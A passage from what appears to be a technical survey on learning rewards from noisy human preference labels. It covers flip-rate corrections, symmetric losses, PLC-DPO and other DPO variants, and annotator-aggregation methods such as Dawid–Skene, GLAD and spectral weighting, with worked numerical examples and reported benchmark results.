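| 0.35 | 1.44 | no limit | almost none |

Guessing too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but a guess of g = 0.2 is enough to get the 58% gamble right. Guessing too high is much worse. At g = 0.35, the model can predict at most 65% agreement, but 65.2% of the labels favour the better clip, so its fitted reward grows until something else limits it.

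Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate e by cross-validation. This is difficult when most pairs are close, because near a tie the labels depend only on the product (1 − 2e)d, so a high flip rate can't be distinguished from a small reward difference d. Comparisons with an obvious answer are more useful, since nearly all labels that contradict that answer are flips. Trusted test items could therefore provide an estimate of e, even without the workers' identity numbers, if workers slip as often on easy items as on hard ones.

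### Dropping and reversing suspect labels

Another approach is to look for the flipped labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a large loss early in training is suspect. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this to robot control. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most 0.2, it gives each correct label a probability of at least 82%, so a flipped label has a probability of at most 18% and a loss of at least 1.7. RIME recalculates this minimum loss for flipped labels from the largest loss among the labels it last trusted, adds an allowance that shrinks during training, and drops labels whose loss exceeds the total. If the model gives a label a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label instead of dropping it.

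With 30% of scripted labels flipped, RIME reached an average return of 741 on Walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. Without the step that reverses labels, RIME's average return on Walker was 693 and its success rate on the button task was 51%. Reversing labels therefore seems to add to the benefit of dropping them, although results varied a lot between the five runs.

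The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics for 100 labels on how well a one-legged robot did backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted an expert's reward function, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. If every label had been equally likely to be flipped, 100 labels on close pairs would have carried as much information as four error-free labels. More likely, the contradictions were concentrated in close calls, or the students had a different idea of a good backflip.

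RIME is hard to apply fully in batch learning because it starts by letting the robot explore and training the reward model to predict how novel each state is before any labels arrive, which a fixed dataset does not allow. On Walker with 30% errors, removing this initial phase lowered the return from 741 to 457. RIME's threshold also assumes that a good model can predict every correct label confidently. On a near tie, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.69, so a rule based on loss can misclassify honest disagreement as error.

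### Losses that need no flip rate

For some losses the flips cancel without any correction. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K, where z is the fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice. Averaging over flips then gives

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

which has the same minimum as the clean loss for any e below one half. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − P, which stops growing when a label strongly contradicts the model. The ordinary loss isn't symmetric, because the sum of its two values grows with the gap.

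Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, compared the sigmoid loss with the ordinary loss on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They trained for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss ranked 80.9% of new pairs correctly and the ordinary loss 66.2%. With unlimited data the ordinary loss would also have preserved the order, so it probably did worse here because the model memorised flipped labels.

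They also proved that flips that depend on position do no extra harm. Suppose workers never flip a correct "first" label but flip 20% of correct "second" labels. If each position holds the better item half the time, these flips affect the loss the same way as a uniform flip rate of 10%.

Symmetric losses recover which item is better but not by how much. Order alone is not enough for a robot whose actions have uncertain consequences, so these losses cannot determine whether Walker should take the safe or the risky step. Nishimori and colleagues show that a correct order is enough to improve on the starting policy when the policy only picks one answer to a question.

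### Direct preference optimisation and PLC-DPO

Most recent tests of these ideas use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. It needs no separate reward model, because the language model's own probabilities define one:

implied reward = β · log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

The difference in implied reward between two answers replaces the gap in the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In the ideal solution, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 when d = 1, but falls to about 42 if flipped labels shrink d to 0.374.

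Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO with the unbiased loss *robust DPO*. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, decide separately for each comparison whether to keep its label, reverse it or treat it as a tie. They take the implied reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, subtract the running average over recent comparisons and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, feeds three scores:

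- keep: z/τ₁
- reverse: −z/τ₁
- tie: −|z|/τ₂

Each score also includes a constant for how common that case is at the start, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how sharply the scores respond to z. The scores are exponentiated and divided by their sum to give three weights. With equal constants and both τ set to 1, a z of −1 gives 11% for keeping the label, 79% for reversing it and 11% for a tie. The training loss uses these weights to combine the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label and a penalty on large gaps. Training begins with plain DPO. The correction takes effect later, and only to the extent that one of the three weights dominates.

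Because the method subtracts the average gap, it can lean towards reversing a label that the model supports. For example, if the average gap is 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 1 gives z = −1. Cho and colleagues' diagnostics show that the reversals are imprecise. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on reversing was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the others. Since the others are four times as numerous, they received more than 60% of the total reversing weight. Some of them may have been errors in the original data, though, because a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the original labels. Reversal still seems to account for most of the method's advantage over DPO. Without it, the average win rate against DPO across four sets of test questions fell from 59% to 52% on data with no added flips.

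### Noise-injection experiments on language models

In a noise-injection experiment, researchers flip a known share of the labels and measure how much worse the trained model gets. Nishimori and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for one pass over 20,000 comparisons. They used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and, separately, a collection called UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's answers to 1,024 test questions beat reference answers:

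| Loss | Anthropic, 0% flipped | Anthropic, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's score by only about five points. The unbiased loss did no better, even with the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, had found it more robust than ordinary DPO on film reviews and the Anthropic data.

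Short training may explain the lack of an effect. At the start every gap is zero, so each loss gives all labels the same weight. At e = 0.3, that weight is 0.5 for the ordinary loss, 1.25 for the unbiased one and 0.2 for the conservative one. The losses therefore differ only in step size at first, and common training algorithms largely adjust for this, so a correction can make a difference only once the gaps have grown.

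The sigmoid loss did better on both datasets, but much of its lead on UltraFeedback was there before any labels were flipped. Either it corrects errors already in the data, or it helps for reasons unrelated to errors. The averages cover ten sets of generated answers, so chance in generating answers does not explain the lead, but a second training run could still give a different ranking.

Cho and colleagues report much larger differences. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared each method with ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped data. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons and ROPO, which mixes the ordinary and sigmoid losses and filters out suspect labels, won 57%. A baseline labelled "rDPO" won only 27%, but the description of the experiment uses this abbreviation for a method that corrects for answer length, so the result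 may not be for robust DPO. The test has only 80 questions, so the margin of error is around 11 points. On the same questions, PLC-DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs.

The tests on two other datasets, with a 7-billion-parameter model, are more convincing. The win rates are against DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three sets of questions. PLC-DPO won 50% and 51% without added flips, and 72% and 70% with 30% of labels flipped. ROPO came close with 30% flipped, at 69% on both datasets, but won only 26% on one of them without added flips. PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO is therefore that it does little harm when no flips are added, rather than that it copes better with heavy noise.

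How much noise a model tolerates also depends on the task. Im and Li trained Llama models to tell statements that express a given attitude from statements that express the opposite, raising the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points. They used three common losses without corrections and averaged the results over ten runs. For one attitude, the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy stayed high until the flip rate was large. For another, the representations were closer together, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%, so a dataset with clear-cut comparisons may need no correction.

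Graded labels, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", are similarly robust. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on a seven-level scale and let the model learn where each level begins. Shifting every label by one level hardly changed accuracy. Replacing 25% of the labels at random did no harm either, and the model still learned something useful with 50% replaced. These percentages overstate the error rate, because a random replacement points the wrong way only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of them.

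### Errors that depend on the comparison

All these experiments inject errors regardless of the content of each comparison, but people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Suppose the flip rate is 0.45 for close pairs and 0.05 for clear ones, and half the pairs are close. A constant-rate correction would use the average, 0.25. For a close pair with a true difference of 0.5, the corrected fit is only 0.10. For a clear pair with a true difference of 2, 84% of the labels favour the better clip. A flip rate of 0.25 allows at most 75%, so the fitted difference grows without limit.

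The damage is worse where most workers make the same mistake, as they might if a lunge before a fall looks like fast progress. With a flip rate of 0.6 and a true difference of 1, the ordinary fit gives a difference of −0.19, which reverses the order. Correcting for an average flip rate of 0.25 changes the estimate to −0.37, about twice as far in the wrong direction. Symmetric losses don't fix this, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors that depend on the comparison.

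The formulas still work if each comparison has its own known error rate, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains for classification in general. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to learn these rates for language models in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They put a separate e for each comparison into the likelihood and predict it by logistic regression from the two answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the model, and their implied rewards. A label has no influence if its predicted rate is one half, and it counts in reverse if the rate is higher. After an initial period of training, the method alternates between updating the language model and updating the predicted rates.

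The labels alone cannot separate a flip rate from a reward difference. If 59.2% of labels favour one answer, the flip rate may be 0.3 and the reward difference 1, or the flip rate may be zero and the difference 0.374. Xu and colleagues' method can distinguish these cases only through its assumptions about how flips depend on the three properties. One assumption is that swapping the two answers leaves the flip rate unchanged, so the method uses the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer. This suits annotators who tire of long texts, but not annotators who always pick the longer answer. Those annotators are right whenever the longer answer is better and wrong whenever it is worse, even if the size of the length difference is the same in both cases.

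## Combining several annotators' labels for the same comparison

Collecting labels from several people for the same comparison gives some evidence about which answer is right, which a single label can't provide. *Aggregation* uses this evidence to produce one label, or one probability, before reward learning starts. The methods in this section assume that every comparison has a single right answer, so they don't solve the problem of annotators who disagree because their preferences differ.

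### Majority and weighted votes

Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. Adding a fourth worker and settling ties by coin toss leaves accuracy at 78.4%, while five workers reach 83.7%. Voting lowers accuracy when most workers make the same mistake. If each worker has only a 40% chance of labeling a comparison correctly, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time.

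Equal votes waste information when workers differ in skill. Take one worker with an accuracy of 0.9 and two with 0.6. The majority is right if the best worker is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the best worker is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The best worker alone would do better. If the accuracies are known, the most probable answer comes from a weighted vote, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derive from maximum likelihood. When a worker is equally accurate for both answers, the weight is the log-odds of being right:

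weight = log(p / (1 − p))

This gives the best worker a weight of 2.20 and the other two 0.41 each. The two weaker workers cannot outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Overruling the best worker would take six weaker workers who all agree. A worker who is right only 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, which reverses that worker's labels.

The weights also give the probability that one walk is better than the other. If the best worker picks the first walk and the other two pick the second, the odds in favour of the first are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, which is a probability of 80%. The label y in the Bradley–Terry loss should instead be the share of people who would prefer the first walk. Using 0.8 as y would push the reward gap towards log 4, or 1.39, however different the two walks are.

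### The Dawid–Skene model

In practice, the workers' accuracies are unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a method for estimating them together with the right answers, and it is still the standard starting point (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). The model treats the right answer to each comparison as hidden and gives every worker a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each possible label for each possible right answer. With two answers, a worker's matrix has two free numbers: how often the worker says "first" when the first clip is better, and how often the worker says "first" when the second clip is better. The model assumes that the workers' labels are independent given the right answer.

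The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between two steps. The maximisation step estimates the confusion matrices from the current guesses about the right answers, and the expectation step updates those guesses using the matrices. Here four workers label six comparisons, and worker D presses "first" every time:

| Comparison | A | B | C | D | Votes for "first" | Probability of "first" after one round |
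|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first | first | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | first | first | second | first | 75% | 97% |
| 3 | first | first | first | first | 100% | 99.5% |
| 4 | second | second | second | first | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | second | second | first | first | 50% | 31% |
| 6 | second | second | second | first | 25% | 6% |

The procedure starts by treating the vote shares as probabilities. They add up to 3.75 comparisons in which the first clip is better and 2.25 in which the second is. Worker A said "first" on comparisons 1 to 3, which account for 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75 of the 3.75, or 73%, and for 0.25 of the 2.25, or 11%. The same calculation for everyone gives:

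| Worker | Says "first" when the first clip is better | Says "first" when the second clip is better |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 11% |
| C | 67% | 22% |
| D | 100% | 100% |

In comparison 5, the vote is tied. The prior odds of "first" are 3.75 / 2.25 = 1.67. Worker A's "second" multiplies them by 0.27 / 0.89 = 0.3, and so does B's. Worker C's "first" multiplies them by 0.67 / 0.22 = 3. D's "first" multiplies them by 1, because D gives that answer whatever the truth is. The resulting odds are 0.45, a probability of 31%, so "second" is the more likely answer. Another round lowers the probability of "first" to 5%.

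Six comparisons are too few to justify that much confidence. Workers A and B never disagree, so each round raises their estimated accuracy, and it would do so even if they shared a misconception. The model would also fit the labels equally well if every correct answer were reversed and every confusion matrix changed to match. Starting from the vote shares leads the procedure to the solution in which most workers are right. It can still converge to a local optimum, and some researchers add prior assumptions about the matrices to constrain it when labels are scarce.

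Ibrahim and colleagues report tests on three datasets with known correct answers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, none of which involves preferences. The Dawid–Skene method lowered the error of the combined labels from 34.9% to 30.0% on judgements of search results, from 21.3% to 12.0% on a bird dataset, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on questions about whether one sentence implies another.

Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy can fail when each item has few votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven annotators per item, and Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven points. A simpler rule, which weights annotators by their agreement with the consensus, gave no improvement with three votes per item. The weights came out nearly equal because each annotator supplied a third of the consensus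 used to judge them, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items. Without hostile annotators, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to about three points. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators made one kind of error more often than the other. Dawid–Skene can model this imbalance because it estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator rather than a single accuracy.

When two clips are randomly assigned to sides of the screen, "first" and "second" refer only to position. The two numbers in the matrix then measure a worker's accuracy and any habit of favouring one side. If no worker favours a side and there is no tie option, one number per worker is enough, so the matrix may help less with preference data than these simulations suggest.

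The plain vote can also be a reasonable choice. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine the answers of eleven language models, and cites studies in which it beat both Dawid–Skene and GLAD (described next) with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. The vote of such a crowd has few errors to correct, and estimating the confusion matrices adds new ones.

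### Item difficulty

Dawid–Skene gives a worker the same error rates on every comparison. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop this assumption in a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties):

P(label is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the worker's ability and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 60% of the time when β is 0.2. A worker with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer. Expectation–maximisation again fits the model, although the maximisation step now needs a numerical search.

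In one simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good annotators labelled 95% of the hard images correctly and bad ones 54%, and everyone labelled the easy images correctly. GLAD's combined labels had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but this must be reversed, because a majority vote would almost never be wrong with 48 good annotators. With 48 bad annotators and two good ones, it should be wrong on about 10% of the images, which is close to the reported 11.2%.

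GLAD's advantage comes from better estimates of annotators' ability. Averaged over all images, the bad annotators are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, so log-odds weights make one good annotator count as much as three bad ones. On the hard images, where annotators disagree, a good annotator should count as much as 18 bad ones. GLAD can attribute the unanimous answers on easy images to the images being easy rather than to the annotators' ability. Once it has estimated the abilities, an item's difficulty affects only how certain the result is, not which answer wins (if both were equally likely beforehand), because β multiplies every vote on that item equally.

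Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. A comparison is usually hard when the reward gap between its two options is small. If β is the size of the gap and α is 1, GLAD's formula is the Bradley–Terry model. An aggregation method that passes on only the winning label therefore discards an estimate of the reward gap, which the reward model has to learn.

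### The spectral meta-learner

Parisi and colleagues found a way to rank annotators without alternating between guesses. Write each label as +1 for "first" and −1 for "second", and suppose each is the right answer half the time. The product of two workers' labels is +1 when both are right or both are wrong, and −1 otherwise. If their errors are independent, the product averages

covariance of workers i and j = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

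where p is a worker's accuracy. Three workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have factors of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so their covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Anyone who knows only these covariances can work backwards: 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 is 0.64, whose square root is the best worker's 0.8.

With more workers, the whole table of covariances has this product form, apart from its diagonal. Its leading eigenvector is, up to scale, the list of numbers (one per worker) whose products best reproduce the table. Sorting the workers by these numbers ranks them by accuracy. The eigenvector pools all pairs of workers, which matters because a single covariance estimated from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.1, while the true covariance of two workers with 70% accuracy is only 0.16. Reversing the sign of every number would fit the table equally well, so the method must assume that most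 workers do better than chance.

The *spectral meta-learner* then uses the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. These weights are proportional to 2p − 1, which approximates the log-odds when accuracies are near one half but gives highly accurate workers too little weight. For example, five workers with 60% accuracy who agree outvote one dissenter with 95% accuracy by 1.0 to 0.9 under the spectral weights, but lose by 2.0 to 2.9 under log-odds weights.

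The method works only if workers' errors are independent, because agreement is its only evidence of skill. Suppose two workers guess but copy each other's guesses. Their covariance is 1, far above the 0.16 of two honest workers with 70% accuracy. It takes at least eight such honest workers for the leading eigenvector of an ordinary covariance matrix to give more weight to them than to the copiers. The section on adversarial annotators discusses coordinated minorities further.

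In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, a related spectral method did worse than majority vote on all three Mechanical Turk datasets, with errors of 43%, 28% and 49%. The method needs every annotator to label every item, whereas crowd workers typically label only some.

### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used simulated crowds to test whether better labels from spectral weighting lead to a better policy. The simulated annotators compared clips by the benchmark's true reward, but differed in how randomly they chose, how much they emphasized the end of the clip and how often they made accidental slips (up to 20%). Most had error rates between 15% and 40%.

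The researchers first drew 100 random crowds for Walker at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 annotators). Spectral weights gave more accurate labels than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to four percentage points, and the advantage was larger when the annotators' error rates varied more. In nearly all crowds, the combined labels were also more accurate than the best member's. The gain appeared even though the simulated annotators' errors are not fully independent given the right answer, since all of them err more on close comparisons.

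They trained policies for only two of these crowds, both with 15 annotators, on three simulated locomotion tasks: Walker, a four-legged robot and a running cheetah. For the first crowd, labels from spectral weights were about four points more accurate than majority votes. Policies trained on them earned higher returns than policies trained on majority votes in all three tasks, and came close to policies trained on error-free labels on Walker and the four-legged robot. For the second crowd, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the returns differed less.

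Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions we can draw about batch learning. Crowd-PrefRL learns online, so the crowd keeps judging new behaviour. The researchers suggest that small improvements in the labels compound over successive rounds of judging, and a policy trained on a fixed set of labels could not benefit from this. They also ran each method ten times and dropped the two best and two worst runs. This protects the average from outliers, but it makes the results look more consistent than they were. For normally distributed returns, the middle six of ten runs vary only about half as much as all ten.

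### Reliability-aware alignment of language models

A method from 2026 comes closer to batch learning, because it trains language models on a fixed set of human labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first apply Dawid–Skene with three possible labels, counting a tie as an answer of its own. They drop the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly. For each remaining comparison, they then weight the votes for either side by reliability and compute

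consistency = 1 − entropy of the weighted vote

The consistency score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators scores only 0.03. The DPO loss for each comparison is multiplied by ½(tanh(consistency) + 1), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.88, so an evenly split comparison still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 identified annotators. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, as win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, the first corrected for answer length:

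| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid–Skene labels. They also changed which comparisons entered the training data, since the share of ties rose from 12% under unweighted aggregation to 29%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out close calls rather than correcting errors. Removing the comparisons in which annotators reported the least confidence achieved about half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, but much less on AlpacaEval 2.

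The results were less uniform with other models and training methods. With a Qwen model, the full method scored 77.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.2% for ordinary DPO. The largest improvements came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that is sensitive to bad labels. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the Llama model's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12% to 26%, but the same model had scored 32% before this training.

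HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels (first, second and so on) as if it were one annotator. Different people may have filled the same position in different comparisons. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that estimating individual reliability helps, even though the label distributions differed systematically between positions.

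### More labels or more comparisons?

Chhan and colleagues collected 15 labels for every comparison. They did not test whether collecting one label each for 15 times as many comparisons would have trained a better policy. Unlabelled pairs are rarely scarce in batch learning, since 1,000 recorded clips can form almost half a million pairs.

Suppose the budget pays for 3,000 labels, each right 70% of the time. Near a tie, label errors multiply the information by the factor (1 − 2e)² from the previous section, so labeling 3,000 comparisons once each gives as much information as 3,000 × 0.4² = 480 error-free labels. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons lowers the error rate to 21.6%, but gives only as much information as 1,000 × 0.568² = 323 error-free labels. This assumes that all three annotators are trying to report the same answer. If they instead judge a near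 tie independently, the majority votes are equivalent to 360 error-free labels, still fewer than 480.

In that second case, the loss comes from voting, which reduces a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict to the same label. Keeping all three labels for each comparison would give 480 again. Voting also distorts the reward gaps. If 60% of people prefer one clip, the right gap is 0.41. But a vote among 15 people picks that clip 79% of the time, so a reward model fitted to such votes would learn a gap of 1.31.

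*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes the general case of m labels per item. If the assumed model of how people label is right, the variance of the estimated classifier shrinks as 1/m when training on all labels, but only as about 1/√m when training on majority votes. With 16 labels per item, these factors are 1/16 and 1/4, up to constants. If the assumed model is wrong, extra labels per item may stop helping when training on all labels, but majority-vote training still improves at its slower rate.

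*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that networks trained on majority labels classified better than networks trained on all the repeated labels, at every noise level and number of repetitions tested. This is consistent with the theory if the training loss described the errors badly, and a network can also fit individual wrong labels. The experiment shows that voting can be the better way to use repeated labels that have already been collected, but it doesn't settle whether to buy them in the first place.

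Collecting several labels per comparison does make the combined label more trustworthy, which matters for a test set. If workers are each 70% accurate, a majority vote of fifteen is correct 95% of the time. The repeated labels provide the overlap that Dawid–Skene and the spectral method use to estimate each worker's reliability. They also give some protection when the loss isn't corrected for flipped labels. With an error rate of 30%, a majority vote of three raises the ceiling on fitted reward gaps from 0.85 to 1.29.

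A third worker cannot change the majority if the first two agree, so asking a third only after a disagreement gives the same verdicts with fewer labels. If each worker is 70% accurate, the first two disagree 42% of the time, and a comparison needs 2.42 labels on average instead of 3. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) extends this idea by collecting labels until the estimated probability of an answer is high enough. In simulations with ten annotators, the method needed 2.75 labels per image at its most accurate setting, compared with 4.78 for the method that needed the next fewest. With less reliable annotators, it needed 4.07, compared with 5.

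### Choosing what to ask

A researcher can also choose which comparisons to label. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), the best choice depended on the labeling budget. When labels were scarce, the most useful ones came from pairing items as in a Swiss chess tournament, favoring pairs whose outcome would be most informative. With an almost unlimited budget, a method based on two classical voting rules gave better rankings than random pairs.

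Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined active selection of the actions to be labelled with estimates of each trainer's reliability. Four simulated trainers, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, labelled a program's actions as right or wrong. After each attempt, the program selected the actions whose optimality was most uncertain for labelling, and it updated its estimate of each trainer's accuracy as the labels came in. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, this kept blood glucose in the target range 54% to 89% of the time during training, depending on the patient, compared with 50% to 80% when the actions were selected at random.

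Asking about uncertain actions helped considerably in maze-like tasks where the program had to pass through particular gates, but hardly at all where many routes led to the goal. The program could also practise the task and received its ordinary reward, neither of which is available in batch learning from comparisons. A batch version would have to select from recorded clips, for instance those on which several reward models disagree.

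Such a rule tends to select close pairs, which people mislabel most often. At the previous section's flip rates of 0.45 for close pairs and 0.05 for clear ones, one label on a clear pair (true gap 2) carries about 30 times as much information about that pair's gap as one label on a close pair (true gap 0.5). A selection rule that ignores workers' error rates could therefore spend most of the budget on the comparisons they most often get wrong.

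## Estimating the reward and each annotator's reliability together

Dawid–Skene and the spectral method estimate workers' reliability from their labels on shared comparisons, but a fixed budget often yields more information when each comparison gets only one label. Researchers can still estimate reliability in that case by fitting it together with the reward, provided the records include worker IDs. The reward model predicts which clip each worker should have chosen, and workers whose labels match these predictions more often get more influence on the next version of the reward.

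### Comparing annotators who share no comparisons

Suppose worker 1 has compared walk A with B and B with C many times, and prefers A to B with log-odds of 0.8 and B to C with log-odds of 0.6. If log-odds are proportional to the reward gap, worker 1 would prefer A to C with log-odds of 1.4. Worker 2 has compared only A with C, and prefers A with log-odds of 0.7. Worker 2 therefore responds half as strongly to the same gap, although the two workers have labelled no pair in common.

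This works because the comparisons link the same three walks. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) proved that, for models of this kind, the labels determine every reward and reliability up to an added constant and a common factor if chains of comparisons connect all the trajectories and chains of shared comparisons with unequal rewards connect all the workers. Sharing comparisons is sufficient but, as the example shows, not always necessary.

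If worker 2 had judged only walks D and E, and each walk had its own separate reward, nothing would connect the two workers. A reward model that takes states and actions as inputs can connect them, because it gives similar walks similar rewards. Once the model has learned from worker 1's labels that faster walks are better, it can predict how worker 2 should label two unfamiliar walks that differ in speed. This still requires the workers' comparisons to overlap in content. If worker 1 saw only walks that differ in speed and worker 2 only walks that differ in posture, neither worker's labels could be used to check the other's. Hosseini and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover workers who are connected only through a shared network, and they point out that how much one worker's labels help with another's depends on the network and the data. Assigning comparisons to workers at random, rather than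 giving each worker a single kind of clip, provides overlap in content at no extra cost.

### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Let d be the reward of the first clip minus that of the second. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each worker a probability q of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model produces, and otherwise reverses it:

P("first") = qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(−d)

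This is the earlier flip-rate formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − q, for every worker. A guesser has a q of one half. The Boltzmann model, named after a formula from physics, instead multiplies the reward gap by the worker's reliability b:

P("first") = σ(bd)

A worker with b = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with b = 0 guesses. Both models allow for workers who reverse their answers, through a q below one half or a negative b. The table shows how often two imperfect workers choose the better clip:

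| Reward gap d | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Boltzmann, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 92% |

The two models are nearly the same except on easy comparisons. In Crowd-BT, a worker still makes some errors however obvious the answer is, which suits someone who sometimes presses the wrong key or doesn't always watch the clips. In the Boltzmann model, the error rate falls toward zero as the reward gap between the clips grows, which suits an attentive worker who has trouble seeing small differences.

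Under the wrong model, a worker's estimated reliability depends on which comparisons the worker happened to get. For the careless worker in the table (q = 0.8), the best-fitting b is 0.59 if the worker labels only pairs with a gap of 0.5, but 0.27 if the worker labels only pairs with a gap of 5, because the Boltzmann model can explain mistakes on easy pairs only by very low reliability. The choice of model also affects the reward. When one of the two workers contradicts a gap of 5, the label pushes the gap down with a slope of 0.46 under the Boltzmann model, but only 0.02 under Crowd-BT, which treats the label as probably a slip.

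Neither model describes a worker who tends to choose the clip on the left. If the sides are swapped at random, such a worker looks like someone who guesses some of the time. Factor-BT, one of the methods compared in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), represents this habit directly. It mixes the Bradley–Terry probability with a second probability that depends on irrelevant features such as screen position, and estimates how strongly each worker responds to them. This requires records of where each clip appeared.

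### What the labels cannot determine

As with ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards, the labels cannot determine a constant added to every reward. Shejole and colleagues' method, BoRaEM, sets this constant by shifting the average reward to zero.

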